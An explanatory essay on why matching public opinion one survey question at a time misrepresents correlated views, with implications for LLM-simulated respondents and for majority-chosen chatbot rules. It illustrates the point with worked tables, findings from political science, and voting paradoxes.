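# Matching public opinion one question at a time: correlated opinions and incoherent combinations in AI systems

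## What is lost when each question's split is matched separately?

Some AI developers and researchers ask members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. Others have a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, answer a survey in place of people, usually to test a questionnaire or a product cheaply. They usually check the results one question at a time, so if 60% of people say yes, 60% of the system's answers should be yes too. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, call this a low bar. For example, a model could reproduce the level of support for two policies but miss that people who support one tend to oppose the other. A system can therefore match the public on every question and still produce combinations of opinions that almost nobody holds.

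Two statements from *Collective Constitutional AI* illustrate the problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this project with the Collective Intelligence Project, and about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. One statement was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. Another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither reached the final list, because the two groups of voters that the software had identified did not agree on them.

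Suppose (the figures are invented) that each statement had won a yes from exactly half of the voters. The public might then consist of two camps, one for the common good and one for liberty:

| | Liberty first: yes | Liberty first: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good first: yes | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Common good first: no | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

It might also consist of people who always answer the two questions alike. Half of them say yes to everything, and the other half think that neither principle deserves general priority:

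| | Liberty first: yes | Liberty first: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good first: yes | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Common good first: no | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Or the two answers might have nothing to do with each other:

| | Liberty first: yes | Liberty first: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good first: yes | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Common good first: no | 25% | 25% | 50% |
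| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A pollster who reported the two questions separately would publish the same two figures for all three publics.

A *split* is the share of a population giving each answer to one question. Statisticians call it the marginal distribution because the figures appear in the margins of tables like these. An *answer profile* is one person's complete set of answers to a list of questions, so two yes/no questions allow four profiles. The *joint distribution* is the share of the population with each profile, and its figures appear inside the table.

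*Correlation* measures how strongly two answers go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Write p and q for the shares saying yes to the two questions, and p11 for the share saying yes to both. Then

correlation = (p11 − pq) / √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

The numerator is the difference between the actual overlap and the overlap expected if the two questions were unrelated. The denominator only rescales that difference. The three tables have correlations of −1, 1 and 0.

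*Independent sampling* means drawing the answer to each question from its split without regard to the answers already given. Over many draws, it produces the last of the three tables, no matter which public the splits came from. It is easy to do by accident. Unless something else links the conversations, a researcher samples independently by asking a model each question in a fresh conversation, getting the proportions right, and then combining the answers into "respondents".

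Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, use the two extreme tables to prove that splits cannot identify respondents. The two publics have identical splits on each question but share no answer pairs, and on the proof's distance measure they are as far apart as two distributions can be. In their everyday example, people who report high satisfaction with life often report being happy too, but a simulator can get the number of satisfied people and the number of happy people right without giving both answers to the same people.

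### How much the splits pin down

The splits do rule some things out. The share saying yes to both questions cannot exceed the share saying yes to either one of them. And if the two yes groups together add up to more than the whole population, they have to overlap by at least the excess. So

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ p11 ≤ min(p, q)

These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds. For two 50/50 questions they run from 0 to 50%, which is every table that such a public could possibly have. For lopsided questions they are much tighter. If 90% of people want a chatbot to be honest and 90% want it to be polite, then between 80% and 90% want both, and a researcher who knows only the splits already knows nearly everything about that pair. Anthropic reported a high degree of consensus on most of its statements, so for many pairs of rules in that exercise there can have been little to lose. The trouble sits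 with the contested statements. (It also grows with the length of the list. Ten rules with 90% support each might have anywhere from nobody to 90% of the public behind all ten, since a different tenth of the public could object to each.)

Unequal splits also limit how strong a correlation can get. If 90% say yes to one question and 50% to another, at most 50% can say yes to both, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.33. A low correlation between two such questions can therefore reflect the splits as much as how loosely people connect the two issues.

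Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, calculated the bounds for real records from a September 2019 wave of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing survey panel. The questions concern household finances rather than opinions, but the arithmetic is the same. Among the respondents, 52.1% had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. Given only those two figures, the share with both debts could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. If the two debts were independent, it would be 21.1%. The actual share was 28.0%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28.

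That connection is moderate, but sampling respondents independently from perfectly accurate splits would still miss about a quarter of the people who have both debts. Researchers studying financial vulnerability would want to find those people.

More information does not always help, either. Wu and Xiao considered a researcher who also has one table linking credit-card debt to owning investments outside a retirement account, and another linking car loans to owning such investments, but none linking the two debts. A standard way to fill the gap is to assume that the two debts are unrelated within each group, investors and non-investors. This moves the estimate from 21.1% to 21.2%. The researcher can't check the assumption from the two tables, because neither shows how the two debts are related. The bounds don't get any narrower in this case either, and any figure between 0 and 40.6% is "feasible,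 not validated", as Wu and Xiao put it.

The split on each yes/no question is one number, so the splits on n questions supply n numbers. Specifying the full joint distribution takes 2^n − 1, one for each of the 2^n profiles, less one because the shares must add up to 100%. *Dependencies in Multiplex Networks* (2026), a paper on the statistics of networks, restates this standard result. For two questions, the joint distribution has three free numbers and the splits supply two; the missing one is p11 or, equivalently, the correlation. For ten questions, the joint distribution has 1,023 free numbers and the splits supply ten.

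Of the other 1,013, only 45 are correlations between pairs of questions. The remaining 968 concern three or more answers at once, and they can matter even when every pair is uncorrelated. For example, three questions might each split 50/50, with everyone answering yes to either exactly one or all three, and the four possible profiles equally common. Any two of the questions are then uncorrelated, yet half of the eight combinations of answers never occur, and anyone who knows two of a person's answers can work out the third. *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015), which studies such patterns in written language, shows that once the table for every pair of three yes/no variables is fixed, only the strength of this pattern can still vary. Opinions are unlikely to follow such an artificial pattern very often, but a system can match all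 the correlations without matching the joint distribution.

As answer options are added, the joint distribution grows much faster than the splits. Ten questions with five options each have 40 free numbers in their splits and 9,765,624 in their joint distribution. No survey could fill a table that large, so it is reasonable to work with less than the full joint distribution, but that doesn't mean the splits alone are enough.

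### Independence as a guess about people

A researcher who has only the splits but needs whole respondents must assume how answers to different questions are related. There is a respectable argument for assuming they are independent, based on the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Under the principle, someone who knows only certain averages should choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit them, so that the guess contains no pattern beyond what is known. When only the splits are known, this means sampling each answer independently, so the probability of a combination of answers is the product of their shares in the splits.

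The entropy of a pair of answers is the sum of the two answers' entropies minus their mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) describes mutual information as the divergence between the answers' actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so any connection between the answers, in either direction, lowers the entropy. In the three tables at the start, the public whose answers are unconnected has an entropy of two bits, the same as two coin tosses. The other two publics have one bit each, because the first answer determines the second.

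Assuming zero correlation is hard to fault when someone knows nothing else about two opinions, since they have no reason to prefer a positive correlation to a negative one, and zero is in the middle. But that argument is about the guesser's knowledge, while generated respondents represent people, so a correlation of zero between their answers becomes a factual claim about those people. For the two statements about AI, it means that supporters of the common good are exactly as likely as its opponents to want liberty put first, which very few people would claim if asked outright.

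Researchers do know something about which opinions go together. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) pointed out that if a person opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, one can guess with some confidence that they also oppose nationalising industries and steeply progressive income taxes. He called this predictability *constraint*. A researcher who samples each answer independently ignores that knowledge. Respondents generated with zero correlation will also be wrong whether the true correlation is 0.6 or −0.6, even though zero is the sensible average when it is unclear which of the two is right.

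Sampling within known groups weakens the assumption that a person's answers are independent, but doesn't remove it. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tried a sampler that drew each answer from the split within the respondent's own political party. The correlation between separate issues was only 0.49 times as strong among its simulated respondents as among real people. The rest of the human correlation must come from something other than party membership.

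Huang and colleagues prove that matching each question's split is enough, on average, to reproduce any statistic that adds up question by question, such as the proportion giving an answer or the mean total score on a battery of questions. A developer who only wants to know how many rules the average person supports can therefore sample each answer independently. The guarantee does not cover correlations, the share of people with a given combination of views, or the usual measures of a questionnaire's internal consistency. It also does not cover how widely total scores vary from person to person, which is where a divided public differs most from an independently sampled one.

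### Ten questions and two camps

The effect is larger over a whole questionnaire than over two questions. Suppose a questionnaire has ten yes/no questions about how an AI system should behave, and the public is split into two equal camps that prefer opposite answers to every question. On each question, a member gives their camp's preferred answer with probability 0.9, and departures from it are independent across questions.

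Every question then splits 50/50, because half of the public says yes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. To get the correlation between two questions, count an answer as 1 if it follows the first camp's line and 0 if it follows the other's. A member of the first camp gives two 1s with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a member of the other camp does so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41, where unconnected answers would give 0.25. The formula gives (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64. (If a camp's line is yes on one question and no on the other, the correlation between the yeses is −0.64. Only the sign changes.)

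If loyalty drops to 0.65, members depart from their camp's line about one time in three. The splits stay at 50/50, but the correlation falls to 0.09. The table sorts the members of each public by how their ten answers divide between the two lines. An 8–2 person, for example, gives eight answers from one camp's line and two from the other's.

| Division of ten answers between the two lines | Loyalty 0.9 (correlation 0.64) | Loyalty 0.65 (correlation 0.09) | Independent sampling (correlation 0) |
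|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 34.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 9–1 | 38.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| 8–2 | 19.4% | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| 7–3 | 5.7% | 27.3% | 23.4% |
| 6–4 | 1.1% | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| 5–5 | 0.15% | 15.4% | 24.6% |

In the loyal public, about 93% of people are within two answers of a camp line. Sampling each answer independently from exactly the same splits puts only 11% of respondents that close. People who divide their answers 5–5 make up about 0.15% of the loyal public but 24.6% of the generated one. There are 252 possible 5–5 profiles, and about one person in 169,000 in the loyal public holds any given one, compared with one in 1,024 under independent sampling.

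The average number of answers that follow the first camp's line is five in every column, as expected from the result about additive statistics, but the variance is 16.9 in the loyal public and only 2.5 under independent sampling. A researcher who looked only at the generated respondents would see them clustered in the middle and conclude that the public was not polarised.

With loyalty at 0.65, most of this damage goes away. In the real population, 15.4% of people split 5–5, compared with 24.6% under independent sampling, and about 27% are within two answers of a camp line, compared with 11%. Independent sampling still exaggerates the middle, but the real population now has a sizable middle too. The harm from matching splits separately depends on how strong the correlations are, so we can't judge it in general until someone measures them.

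Weak correlations still matter more than people usually assume. Wu and Xiao compare distributions by total variation, the smallest share of the probability that would have to move for one to match the other. In the looser public, that share is 4.5% for any two questions and about 20% for all ten together. In the loyal public, the corresponding figures are 32% and 82%. Small correlations add up as the questionnaire gets longer, because belonging to a camp shifts every answer slightly in the same direction.

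The two-camp public is a simplified model. Real publics have more than two camps, many people who belong to none, and questions on which the supposed opponents agree. In the model, camp membership also accounts for all of the correlation between answers, so a researcher who knew each person's camp could sample answers independently within it and reproduce the public exactly. Real party labels don't account for all of the correlation, as the sampler of Bang and colleagues showed. There is weak evidence that the column for a loyalty of 0.65 is more realistic than the one for 0.9. In the survey behind *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how Americans judge AI answers on political topics, positions on every pair of issues correlated positively once coded as liberal or conservative, but a majority of respondents gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers to the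 four questions each of them received. In the model, 34% of people would give mixed answers to four questions at a loyalty of 0.9, and 81% at 0.65. The comparison is only rough because the real questions did not all divide people evenly.

### What "incoherent" can mean

The only objection so far to a 5–5 profile is that few people have one. The word "incoherent" implies a worse fault, and writers on the subject use it for at least three different faults.

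A set of opinions can be logically contradictory. Converse's example is a person who wants the government to spend more, collect less revenue and improve the balance of its budget, all at once. We can tell without a survey that no government can do all three. Such contradictions are not rare. Converse noted that American adults who favoured expanding welfare services tended to be more insistent than others on cutting taxes. People hold such views comfortably as long as they don't consider them together. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long student questionnaire without mentioning that they were connected. When the students filled in the questionnaire again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent, because the first round had brought the related ideas to mind at about the same time.

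A set of opinions can also be rare among people but consistent. Converse's example is the Shakers, an American religious community that practised celibacy, plain dress and common ownership and kept away from worldly politics. A visitor who knew the Amish would expect the Shakers to distrust machines too, but they prized technical progress, and their inventions included a prototype of the washing machine. The combination surprises the visitor only because it is unfamiliar. A combination that is rare in one decade's data can also be common in another's. Converse observed that the American temperance movement, which by his time seemed a natural partner of the small-town Republican right, had important allies on the urban left eighty years earlier and had justified that alliance equally well from temperance doctrine.

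The remaining fault is that no common reason seems to support the whole set. Suppose someone wants a chatbot to criticise the French government when asked but refuse to criticise the Italian one. The two rules do not contradict each other, but they lack a principle for treating the two countries differently, and finding a good one would remove the fault. Rarity is a poor guide to this fault too. Converse distinguished knowing *what goes with what* from knowing *why*, and he thought most people had only the former. He expected nearly every American of the time to have learned that communists are atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter had even tried to explain the link. People can hold a popular combination of opinions out of little more than habit and party loyalty, while the Shakers presumably had reasons for their rare one.

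Comparing a system's output with survey data can show only whether a combination of opinions is rare. If most people side with one of two camps on every question, a generated respondent who splits ten answers 5–5 is unusual, but may represent a careful thinker who has judged each question on its merits. A generated public with no contradictions would be less like the real one, since Converse found contradictions in people's views on welfare and taxes.

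The two statements about AI fall somewhere in between. If both split 50/50 and answers are sampled independently, a quarter of respondents would tell the chatbot both to put the common good ahead of individual rights and to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Records of how the same people voted on both statements would show whether many people actually do that. Whether it is a contradiction depends on what they mean. Someone who wants liberty to come first in private life and the common good to come first in public emergencies could consistently say yes to both, but a yes/no vote doesn't record that reasoning.

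## How tightly do people's opinions go together?

A *bundle* is a set of positions on different questions that the same people tend to hold. A familiar American example is support for legal abortion, stricter gun laws and higher taxes on the rich. In surveys, ordinary citizens' opinions are only loosely connected, while politicians' are connected quite tightly. If most people's opinions did come in bundles, a system that matched the split of opinion on each question separately would badly misrepresent them.

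### Politicians and the public

Most research on the subject starts from the essay in which Converse introduced constraint. He compared 1958 candidates for the US Congress with a sample of that year's national electorate. Both groups answered similar questions on four domestic issues, such as jobs and federal aid to education, and three foreign ones, such as economic aid and isolationism. For each pair of issues, he calculated a coefficient that is 0 when the positions are unconnected. This coefficient differs from the correlation used so far, so his figures are only roughly comparable with later ones. The averages below ignore each coefficient's sign.

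| Average coefficient | Congressional candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Even within one area of policy, the public's opinions were slightly less connected than the candidates' opinions across two different areas. Sometimes the direction of the connection differed too. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to oppose isolationism, since both were liberal positions at the time. The coefficient for this pair was 0.35 among candidates and −0.17 among the public, so assuming no connection would have predicted the public's opinions better than assuming they followed the candidates' pattern.

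Converse considered the objection that less educated people have organised opinions but can't express them in abstract terms like "liberal" and "conservative". He answered that the coefficients come from positions on specific issues, which people can state without those terms, and that these positions also lack organisation. He thought very few people work out for themselves how a wide range of opinions fits together. Everyone else learns which opinions go together from people who present one position as following from another, and those who pay little attention to politics learn less of this.

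This may also be why bundles of opinions look more common than they are. Converse used the number of rallies each person in his survey had attended to estimate that the least politically sophisticated 21% of the electorate made up only 1% of the audience at a typical rally. Someone who judges the public by the people at rallies will mostly meet those with the most organised opinions.

Politicians' opinions may be less connected than they look, too. Coppock and Green (2022) distinguish static constraint, in which certain opinions occur together, from dynamic constraint, in which changing a person's mind on one issue would lead them to change it on others. They did not find dynamic constraint even in a sample of political elites. Based on an experiment, they suggest a social reason for static constraint: people may be more likely to scold elites for taking inconsistent positions. A joint distribution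 contains only static constraint, so a generated public could match it perfectly and still react unrealistically if someone changed its members' minds about one issue.

### Noisy answers

Low correlations don't necessarily mean that people's opinions are disorganised. Survey respondents misread questions, hesitate between two options and pick one on a whim, and this noise hides part of the connection between their opinions. If a question's reliability is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects stable opinion, and the noise is random, then

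observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first question × reliability of the second)

When half of the variation in each answer is noise, a true correlation of 0.30 shows up in the survey as 0.15.

Converse found that many people gave different answers when interviewers repeated a question two years later, and took this as a sign that they had no real opinion. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that people with fairly stable opinions would produce the same pattern if the questions were vague, and he attributed most of the changes to the questions.

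In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many questions on the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy, because random noise tends to cancel out in an average. Opinions measured this way were much better organised than single questions suggested. They were also more stable, in some cases nearly as stable as party loyalty.

The effect can be large. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, found an average correlation of 0.23 between two American political issues in the same area and 0.12 between issues in different areas. If every pair had exactly these correlations, the correlation between the averages of k questions from each of two areas would be

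k × 0.12 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.23)

With five questions in each area, the correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.31. With ten it reaches 0.39, and adding more questions never raises it above 0.52. Baldassarri and Gelman saw the same kind of increase in their data when they averaged questions.

But averaging removes more than noise. Someone may favour food stamps and oppose a government jobs guarantee for perfectly good reasons, and an average treats that difference as if it were an error. A high correlation between two averages therefore shows that people have general leanings, but it doesn't let anyone predict their answer to a particular question. Vague questions can't easily explain the gap between politicians and the public either, because the candidates answered similar questions far more consistently. (The questions were not identical. On military matters, for example, the candidates answered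 one about military aid and the public one about keeping soldiers abroad.)

The correlation a system should reproduce depends on its purpose. A researcher testing a questionnaire needs generated respondents whose answers are as noisy as real people's. Someone who wants to know what the public would think with clearer questions and more time needs less noise, and therefore stronger correlations than the survey shows. Generated respondents who are more consistent than surveyed ones misrepresent how people answer surveys, but it is harder to say how much they misrepresent what people think.

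### Parties sorted faster than opinions

Baldassarri and Gelman used a long-running American election survey to see whether opinions had become more connected between 1972 and 2004. They coded 47 issues from liberal to conservative and estimated trends for more than 1,000 pairs of issues.

| | Average correlation | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| An issue and party identification | 0.17 | +0.05 |
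| An issue and self-described ideology | 0.22 | +0.04 |
| Two issues | 0.15 | +0.02 |

A change of 0.02 per decade is small. If two questions both split 50/50 and their answers have a correlation of 0.15, someone who knows a person's answer to one can guess the other correctly 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two-camp model produces this correlation when loyalty is about 0.69, so these Americans were on average much closer to the model's looser public than to its loyal one.

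Correlations varied a good deal around the average, and about two thirds of the pairs had one between 0.04 and 0.26. The correlation averaged 0.25 between two economic issues or two civil rights issues, and 0.18 between two moral issues, such as abortion and gay rights. Opinions on foreign and security policy were hardly correlated even with each other.

Correlations between issues and party can rise while those between issues stay the same, because people can change party and keep their opinions. In the early 1970s, when party and views on moral issues were almost unrelated, a voter who opposed abortion but wanted the government to guarantee health insurance could have fit in either party. As the parties moved apart on abortion, that voter might have become a Republican without changing their mind on either issue. Baldassarri and Gelman think most of the change happened this way, as the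 parties became more distinct and voters re-sorted themselves between them.

Party can't explain much of the correlation between issues in these data. If two issues each correlate at 0.17 with party and nothing else links them, their correlation with each other is only about 0.03 (0.17 × 0.17), a fifth of the average in the survey.

People who followed politics closely had more connected opinions than people who followed it only now and then, and their positions on civil rights and moral issues aligned with their party faster. The richest third of Americans also became more consistent on those issues, while among the poorest third, consistency on civil rights barely grew or even fell. A system that applied the average correlation to everyone would overstate the consistency of people with little interest in politics and understate it for people with more.

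These data end in 2004, and the connections have probably strengthened since. In *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, an interview from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the work discussed is by the sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy. They found that Americans' positions on different issues increasingly lined up with each other and with their party. But most respondents in the 2026 survey behind *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* still combined liberal and conservative answers. American National Election Studies (2026), the project whose survey Baldassarri and Gelman used, released the full data from its 2024 survey in May 2026, so researchers can now update the correlations.

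All of these figures are American, and there is no good reason to apply them to other countries. If opinions spread in bundles, the bundles depend on which positions a country's parties and writers have put together. A developer simulating Belgians or Japanese people needs data from that country on how the same people answered several questions. Matching the country's split on each question would not justify using American correlations.

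### Sorting people into types

Researchers have several ways of looking for bundles. *Factor analysis* uses the correlations between all pairs of questions to look for a few underlying scales, such as one from left to right, that could explain them. Converse thought this method suited the candidates' answers, but he noted that textbooks advise against using it on correlations as weak as the public's. A *belief network* is a map of the questions, with a line between any two whose answers are still related after accounting for the answers to all the others. It can show which opinions link the others together, but it doesn't sort people into groups.

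*Latent class analysis* does sort people. It assumes that the population consists of a certain number of classes and that answers are unrelated within each class, as in the two-camp model. The researcher then estimates each class's size and how likely its members are to give each answer. Individual assignments can be quite uncertain even if the classes are real. In the looser two-camp public, an analyst who had everyone's ten answers and knew exactly how likely each camp was to give each answer would still put about 17% of people in the wrong camp.

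The bigger problem is that these methods return groups whether or not the population has any. A researcher who asks a clustering program for six types of citizen will get six, each with an average profile that is easy to name and describe. In a simulation built for another purpose, Baldassarri and Gelman gave people four opinions, each following a bell curve, so that most people were near the middle and there were no separate camps. They then split these people into two clusters by whether their average opinion fell above or below the middle. Even if the four opinions are completely unrelated, the clusters differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on each one. A reader who saw only the cluster averages would think the population had two camps.

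Researchers can check whether two classes describe the data better than one and whether the same classes reappear in a new sample. Both checks are worthwhile, but neither proves that the groups are separate. Data from people spread evenly along a left–right scale will also pass, because people on the left answer differently from people on the right. In that case, the "types" are slices of a continuous scale, and a few more or fewer types would describe it about equally well.

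A safer method is to choose a set of positions in advance and count the people who hold all of them. In the 2004 election survey, 40% of respondents said they were Republicans or leaned that way, but only 6% were Republicans who called themselves conservative, opposed abortion at least in part and took conservative positions on affirmative action and health policy. About 85% of Republicans differed from this set on at least one position, as did almost 90% of Democrats from the liberal equivalent. The test is strict because a single difference is enough to fail it, and many who failed may have agreed with their party on nearly everything. Even so, a simulated American public made up only of consistent conservatives and consistent liberals would have left out most of the country.

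### Do opinions about AI come in bundles?

In spring 2024, a survey for the European Commission put 18 questions about AI and other digital technology to people in all 27 EU countries. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, sorted them into three blocks:

- five on the technology's general impact, for example on the economy and on quality of life;
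- five on its effects and usefulness at work, such as whether it can make accurate decisions;
- eight on particular uses by employers, from improving workers' safety to firing people automatically.

Answers within each block generally correlated positively. For instance, people who approved of one use of AI by employers tended to approve of the others.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also calculated that a single scale could capture 60% of the variation in the block of questions on general impact, 52% in the block on effects on work and 54% in the block on uses by employers. If all pairs of questions in a block of n have the same correlation r, this share is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, so the average correlations must be roughly 0.50, 0.40 and 0.48. These are about twice the average correlation between American political issues in the same area.

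Opinions about AI may be simpler than opinions about politics, if many people are broadly for or against the technology and answer accordingly. But the survey's format probably raises the correlations too. All eight questions about uses by employers have the same opening words and the same four answer options, so a bored respondent who ticks "fairly positive" every time looks consistent. Some questions are closely related, such as those on gathering information about job applicants and on selecting them. The calculations also leave out people with incomplete answers, including those who said "don't know". For the general questions, they cover 11,114 of the 16,835 otherwise eligible working-age respondents, and the people left out may well have had the least organised opinions.

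The three blocks remained distinguishable, so people can be optimistic about AI in general without wanting it to hire and fire people. Similarly, Converse recounts earlier research in which most Americans endorsed freedom and tolerance in general terms, but much of that support disappeared when they were asked about specific cases.

Personal background explains only part of people's attitudes to AI. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained several prediction models on 19 characteristics of each respondent, including age, country, occupation, exposure to AI at work and trust in institutions. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.54 with people's actual average scores on the three blocks, which leaves more than 70% of the variation unexplained. Two people with the same job, age and nationality can disagree about AI, even though each may give fairly consistent answers across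 questions.

Much less is known about how people think AI assistants should behave. None of the 18 questions is about whether a chatbot should refuse risky requests, volunteer its own view or tell users that they are wrong. Someone who wants to keep AI out of hiring might prefer a cautious chatbot or an obedient one, and these answers don't show which is more likely.

People's opinions about how chatbots should behave may be only loosely connected. If people learn bundles of opinions from parties and writers, they have had little time to learn one about chatbots. But some proposed rules borrow from much older arguments. For example, people could answer the two statements about the common good and individual liberty from their existing politics, without thinking about chatbots at all. Rules with political content might then form bundles while rules about tone or length did not, so one typical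 correlation shouldn't be assumed for a whole list of rules.

A survey of ordinary size could measure how tightly people's opinions go together. If 1,000 people answered the same 20 yes/no questions about how an assistant should behave, most of the 190 correlations between pairs of questions would have a margin of error of about 0.06. But each person would have to answer all 20 questions. If half of the sample answered the first ten and the other half answered the rest, the survey would give good estimates of how opinion splits on each question, but no information about how answers to the first ten go with answers to the others.

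## What happens when majority answers are combined into one set of rules?

A company that runs one chatbot for everybody needs a single set of rules. It could hold a separate vote on each proposed rule and adopt those that win a majority. (Anthropic's public exercise was stricter, because a statement also needed agreement between the two groups of voters.) The results of such votes depend only on the split on each rule, so two publics with the same splits adopt the same rules, even if their opinions are correlated in different ways. The number of people who support the whole set depends on the joint distribution of opinions, and it can be zero.

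### A set of rules with no supporters

Suppose 13 people vote on whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinions, remind users to take breaks, and make jokes. Call a complete set of decisions, one for each question, a *package*. YNN is then a chatbot that volunteers opinions but gives no reminders and makes no jokes. The votes are as follows:

| Package | Voters who choose it | Questions on which each of them agrees with NNN |
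|---|---|---|
| YYY | 1 | 0 |
| YYN, YNY, NYY | 1 each | 1 |
| YNN, NYN, NNY | 3 each | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 |

Each rule gets six votes in favour and seven against, so the company adopts none of them. Yet all 13 people wanted at least one of the three, and NNN is the only package that nobody chose.

This example comes, with different labels, from Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker's *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998). The paradox is that the set of answers that wins question by question can have the fewest supporters of any set, alone or tied. Three voters are enough to produce the tied case. If they choose YYN, YNY and NYY, every rule passes 2–1, but nobody voted for YYY.

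Their condition compares each package with its exact opposite. Let n0 be the number of people who chose NNN minus the number who chose YYY. Let n1, n2 and n3 be the same difference for the packages one answer away from NNN: NNY minus YYN, NYN minus YNY, and YNN minus NYY. Then NNN wins all three questions exactly when

n0 + n1 + n2 + n3 > 2 × max(n1, n2, n3)

In the example, the left side is −1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the right side is 4. The paradox occurs when NNN meets this condition and has the fewest supporters. Its majorities then have to come from people who agree with it on only two of the three questions, and this partial support must be spread fairly evenly. If n1, n2 or n3 is zero or negative, there is no paradox.

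A three-question package can have no supporters only if some opinions are negatively correlated. In that case, nobody who sides with the majority on one question sides with it on both of the others, so at least one of those other majority positions is held by no more than half of this group, even though most people overall hold it. In the example, 54% of all voters voted against reminders, but only 43% (three of seven) of those who voted against volunteered opinions did so.

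Independent sampling removes such correlations and so hides the paradox. If a developer generated many voters this way from these splits, about 15.6% (7/13 cubed) would choose NNN, more than would choose any other package. The developer would adopt the same rules as the real public, but would wrongly think they were the most popular combination.

With only two questions, some voters always support both majority answers. Miller (2015) notes in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, an introduction to voting theory, that any two majorities of the same voters must overlap. But the overlap can be small. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to Brams and colleagues, 18% of members voted for both, 36% for only the trade agreement, and 32% for only the budget.

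They also found a case of the full paradox in the ballots that about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters cast on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No voter chose the winning side on all 28. This is not very surprising, because 28 yes/no questions allow about 268 million combinations, and 1.8 million voters could cover less than 1% of them. Even the most common ballots were rare, with 1.75% of voters abstaining on everything and 1.72% voting no on everything.

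Three of the propositions, all environmental bond issues, are better evidence because they allow only eight combinations of yes and no votes. Majorities in the county approved two and rejected the other. Fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, making it the fifth most common, while 26% voted yes on all three and 25% voted no on all three. Brams and colleagues call the result a hodgepodge, which seems a little harsh, since someone who thought one of the three was a waste of money would have had an ordinary reason to vote that way.

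### Why an unchosen package can be a good compromise

In the 13-voter example, nobody gets everything they want from NNN, but nine people get their way on two questions out of three. Majorities taken question by question also have a useful general property. No other package leaves fewer disagreements in total between the voters and the outcome. The proof takes two lines:

1. If a share p of n voters says yes to a question, deciding yes leaves n(1 − p) disagreements and deciding no leaves np, so siding with the majority leaves the fewest.
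2. The total for a package is the sum over its questions, so making every term as small as possible makes the total as small as possible.

NNN conflicts with 18 of the 39 answers that the 13 people gave. YNN, which three people chose, conflicts with 19, and YYY with 21. Brams and colleagues describe the same property as a points system, in which each voter gives a package one point for every answer they agree with and takes one away for every answer they disagree with. The package that wins question by question always has the most points.

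NNN would even beat any other package in a direct vote, if people prefer the package that agrees with them on more questions and abstain when the two are equal. It would win 7–6 against a package that differs on one question, 3–2 against one that differs on two, and 9–4 against YYY. If a company replaced NNN with one of the packages people actually chose, most people with a preference between the two would therefore like the new package less.

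### When most people lose most of the votes

Even when the total number of lost votes is low, the losses can be spread very unevenly. Suppose five people vote YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY. Each rule passes 3–2, so the company adopts YYY. The three people who each wanted only one rule lose on two of the three questions, while the two who wanted all three never lose. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who described it in 1976.

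Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use the same five voters to show that if the company held a final vote between YYY and its exact opposite, NNN would win 3–2, although a majority had just rejected every part of it. Miller finds this less surprising once we notice that a different group of three people carries each rule, and that the three frustrated voters each lose on a different pair of questions.

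In the closely related Ostrogorski's paradox, as Baharav and colleagues define it, the package that wins question by question loses a direct vote against some other package, which need not be its opposite. The usual illustration is an election between two parties, where one takes the more popular side of every issue and the other takes the less popular side. If the same five people each vote for the party they agree with on more issues, the party with the unpopular positions wins.

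Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote. If more than half of the voters lose on more than half of the questions, then more than a quarter of all the answers are on the losing side. Baharav and colleagues also prove that a majority of at least three quarters on every question rules out Ostrogorski's paradox. A list of rules that nearly everyone accepts therefore avoids both paradoxes, and a developer needs to worry about them only when many of the rules are contested.

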